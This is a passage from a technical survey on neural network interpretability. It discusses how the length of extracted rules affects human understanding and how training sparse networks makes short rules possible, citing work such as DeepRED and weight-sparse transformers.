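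Names also make long rules worse. Suppose a reader who goes by the names judges each condition correctly for 85% of images, and the errors are independent. If a rule has two conditions, the reader judges both correctly for 72% of images. The reader judges all the conditions correctly for 44% of images if there are five, and for 2% if there are 24.

### How do people cope with longer rules?

Townsend and colleagues measure interpretability by the total number of conditions, reasoning that longer programs take longer to read and understand. This assumption about readers is reasonable, but neither they nor Odense and Garcez tested it.

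Studies of ordinary rules partly support the idea that shorter rules are easier to understand. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked people to answer questions using models in different formats. People were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. Among the formats, they did best with decision tables, which list every combination of conditions in a grid.

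Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied several kinds of rule complexity separately. More complex rules mainly made people slower and had less effect on their accuracy. Defining new intermediate concepts and using them in other rules slowed people more than repeating terms did. In a chain of rules over neurons, every hidden neuron with its own rule is such a concept. Keeping the rules for hidden neurons avoids the longer rules that substitution produces, but gives the reader more definitions to keep track of.

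People can also follow how a model works and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues showed people simple models that estimate apartment prices. People predicted a model's output better when it used only a few inputs and they could see how it worked. But those who could see how it worked were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

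None of these three studies used rules over neurons. Their terms already meant something to the readers, so people would probably do worse with a rule about neuron 44. To test this directly, researchers could give people a neuron's rule with names attached, vary the number of conditions, and ask them to predict whether the neuron is active on new images. The test could also show whether a shorter, less accurate rule leads to better predictions than a longer one, which is what we need to know to choose β.

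### Training networks to have fewer links

We can train a network so that short rules exist, instead of searching for them in a network that may not have any. If a neuron has only four incoming links, each from a neuron that is either on or off, a table with 16 rows describes it completely.

González and colleagues tried this because DeepRED's success on XOR came from a network that Zilke and colleagues had built by hand, with very few links. When González and colleagues trained fully connected networks of the same shape in the usual way, the success disappeared. Most of the logic ended up in the rules between the inputs and the first hidden layer, and each of these rules depended on most of the inputs. Accuracy on new examples never exceeded 50% and fell as they added training data.

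They therefore retrained the networks in two ways. The first removes links, starting with those whose neighbours are still mostly in place, so that no neuron keeps many more links than the others. After each removal, they retrain the network and restore the link if accuracy doesn't return to within a set distance of the original. The second pushes each hidden neuron towards its highest or lowest activation, so that turning activations into conditions loses less information.

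They report that having fewer links helped rule extraction considerably, and that one threshold per neuron was enough once activations were near the extremes. How much accuracy is lost depends on how large a drop we allow before restoring a link. But they tested the method on Boolean functions chosen in advance, for which compact rules were sure to exist, and we can't assume the same for a photograph classifier. The rules also describe the retrained network, so we would have to use that network in place of the original for the rules to explain the decisions being made.

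In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to small language models by training them from the start with most weights fixed at zero. To find the part of a model that handles a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, they removed everything unnecessary for the task. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predict text equally well, and its neurons often corresponded to recognisable concepts.

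For a model of a given size, fewer links mean worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary one of similar ability. They could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. Even when a model has few links, those links may still be hard to describe. As we saw, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a single short description for less than a third of the weights in such models.
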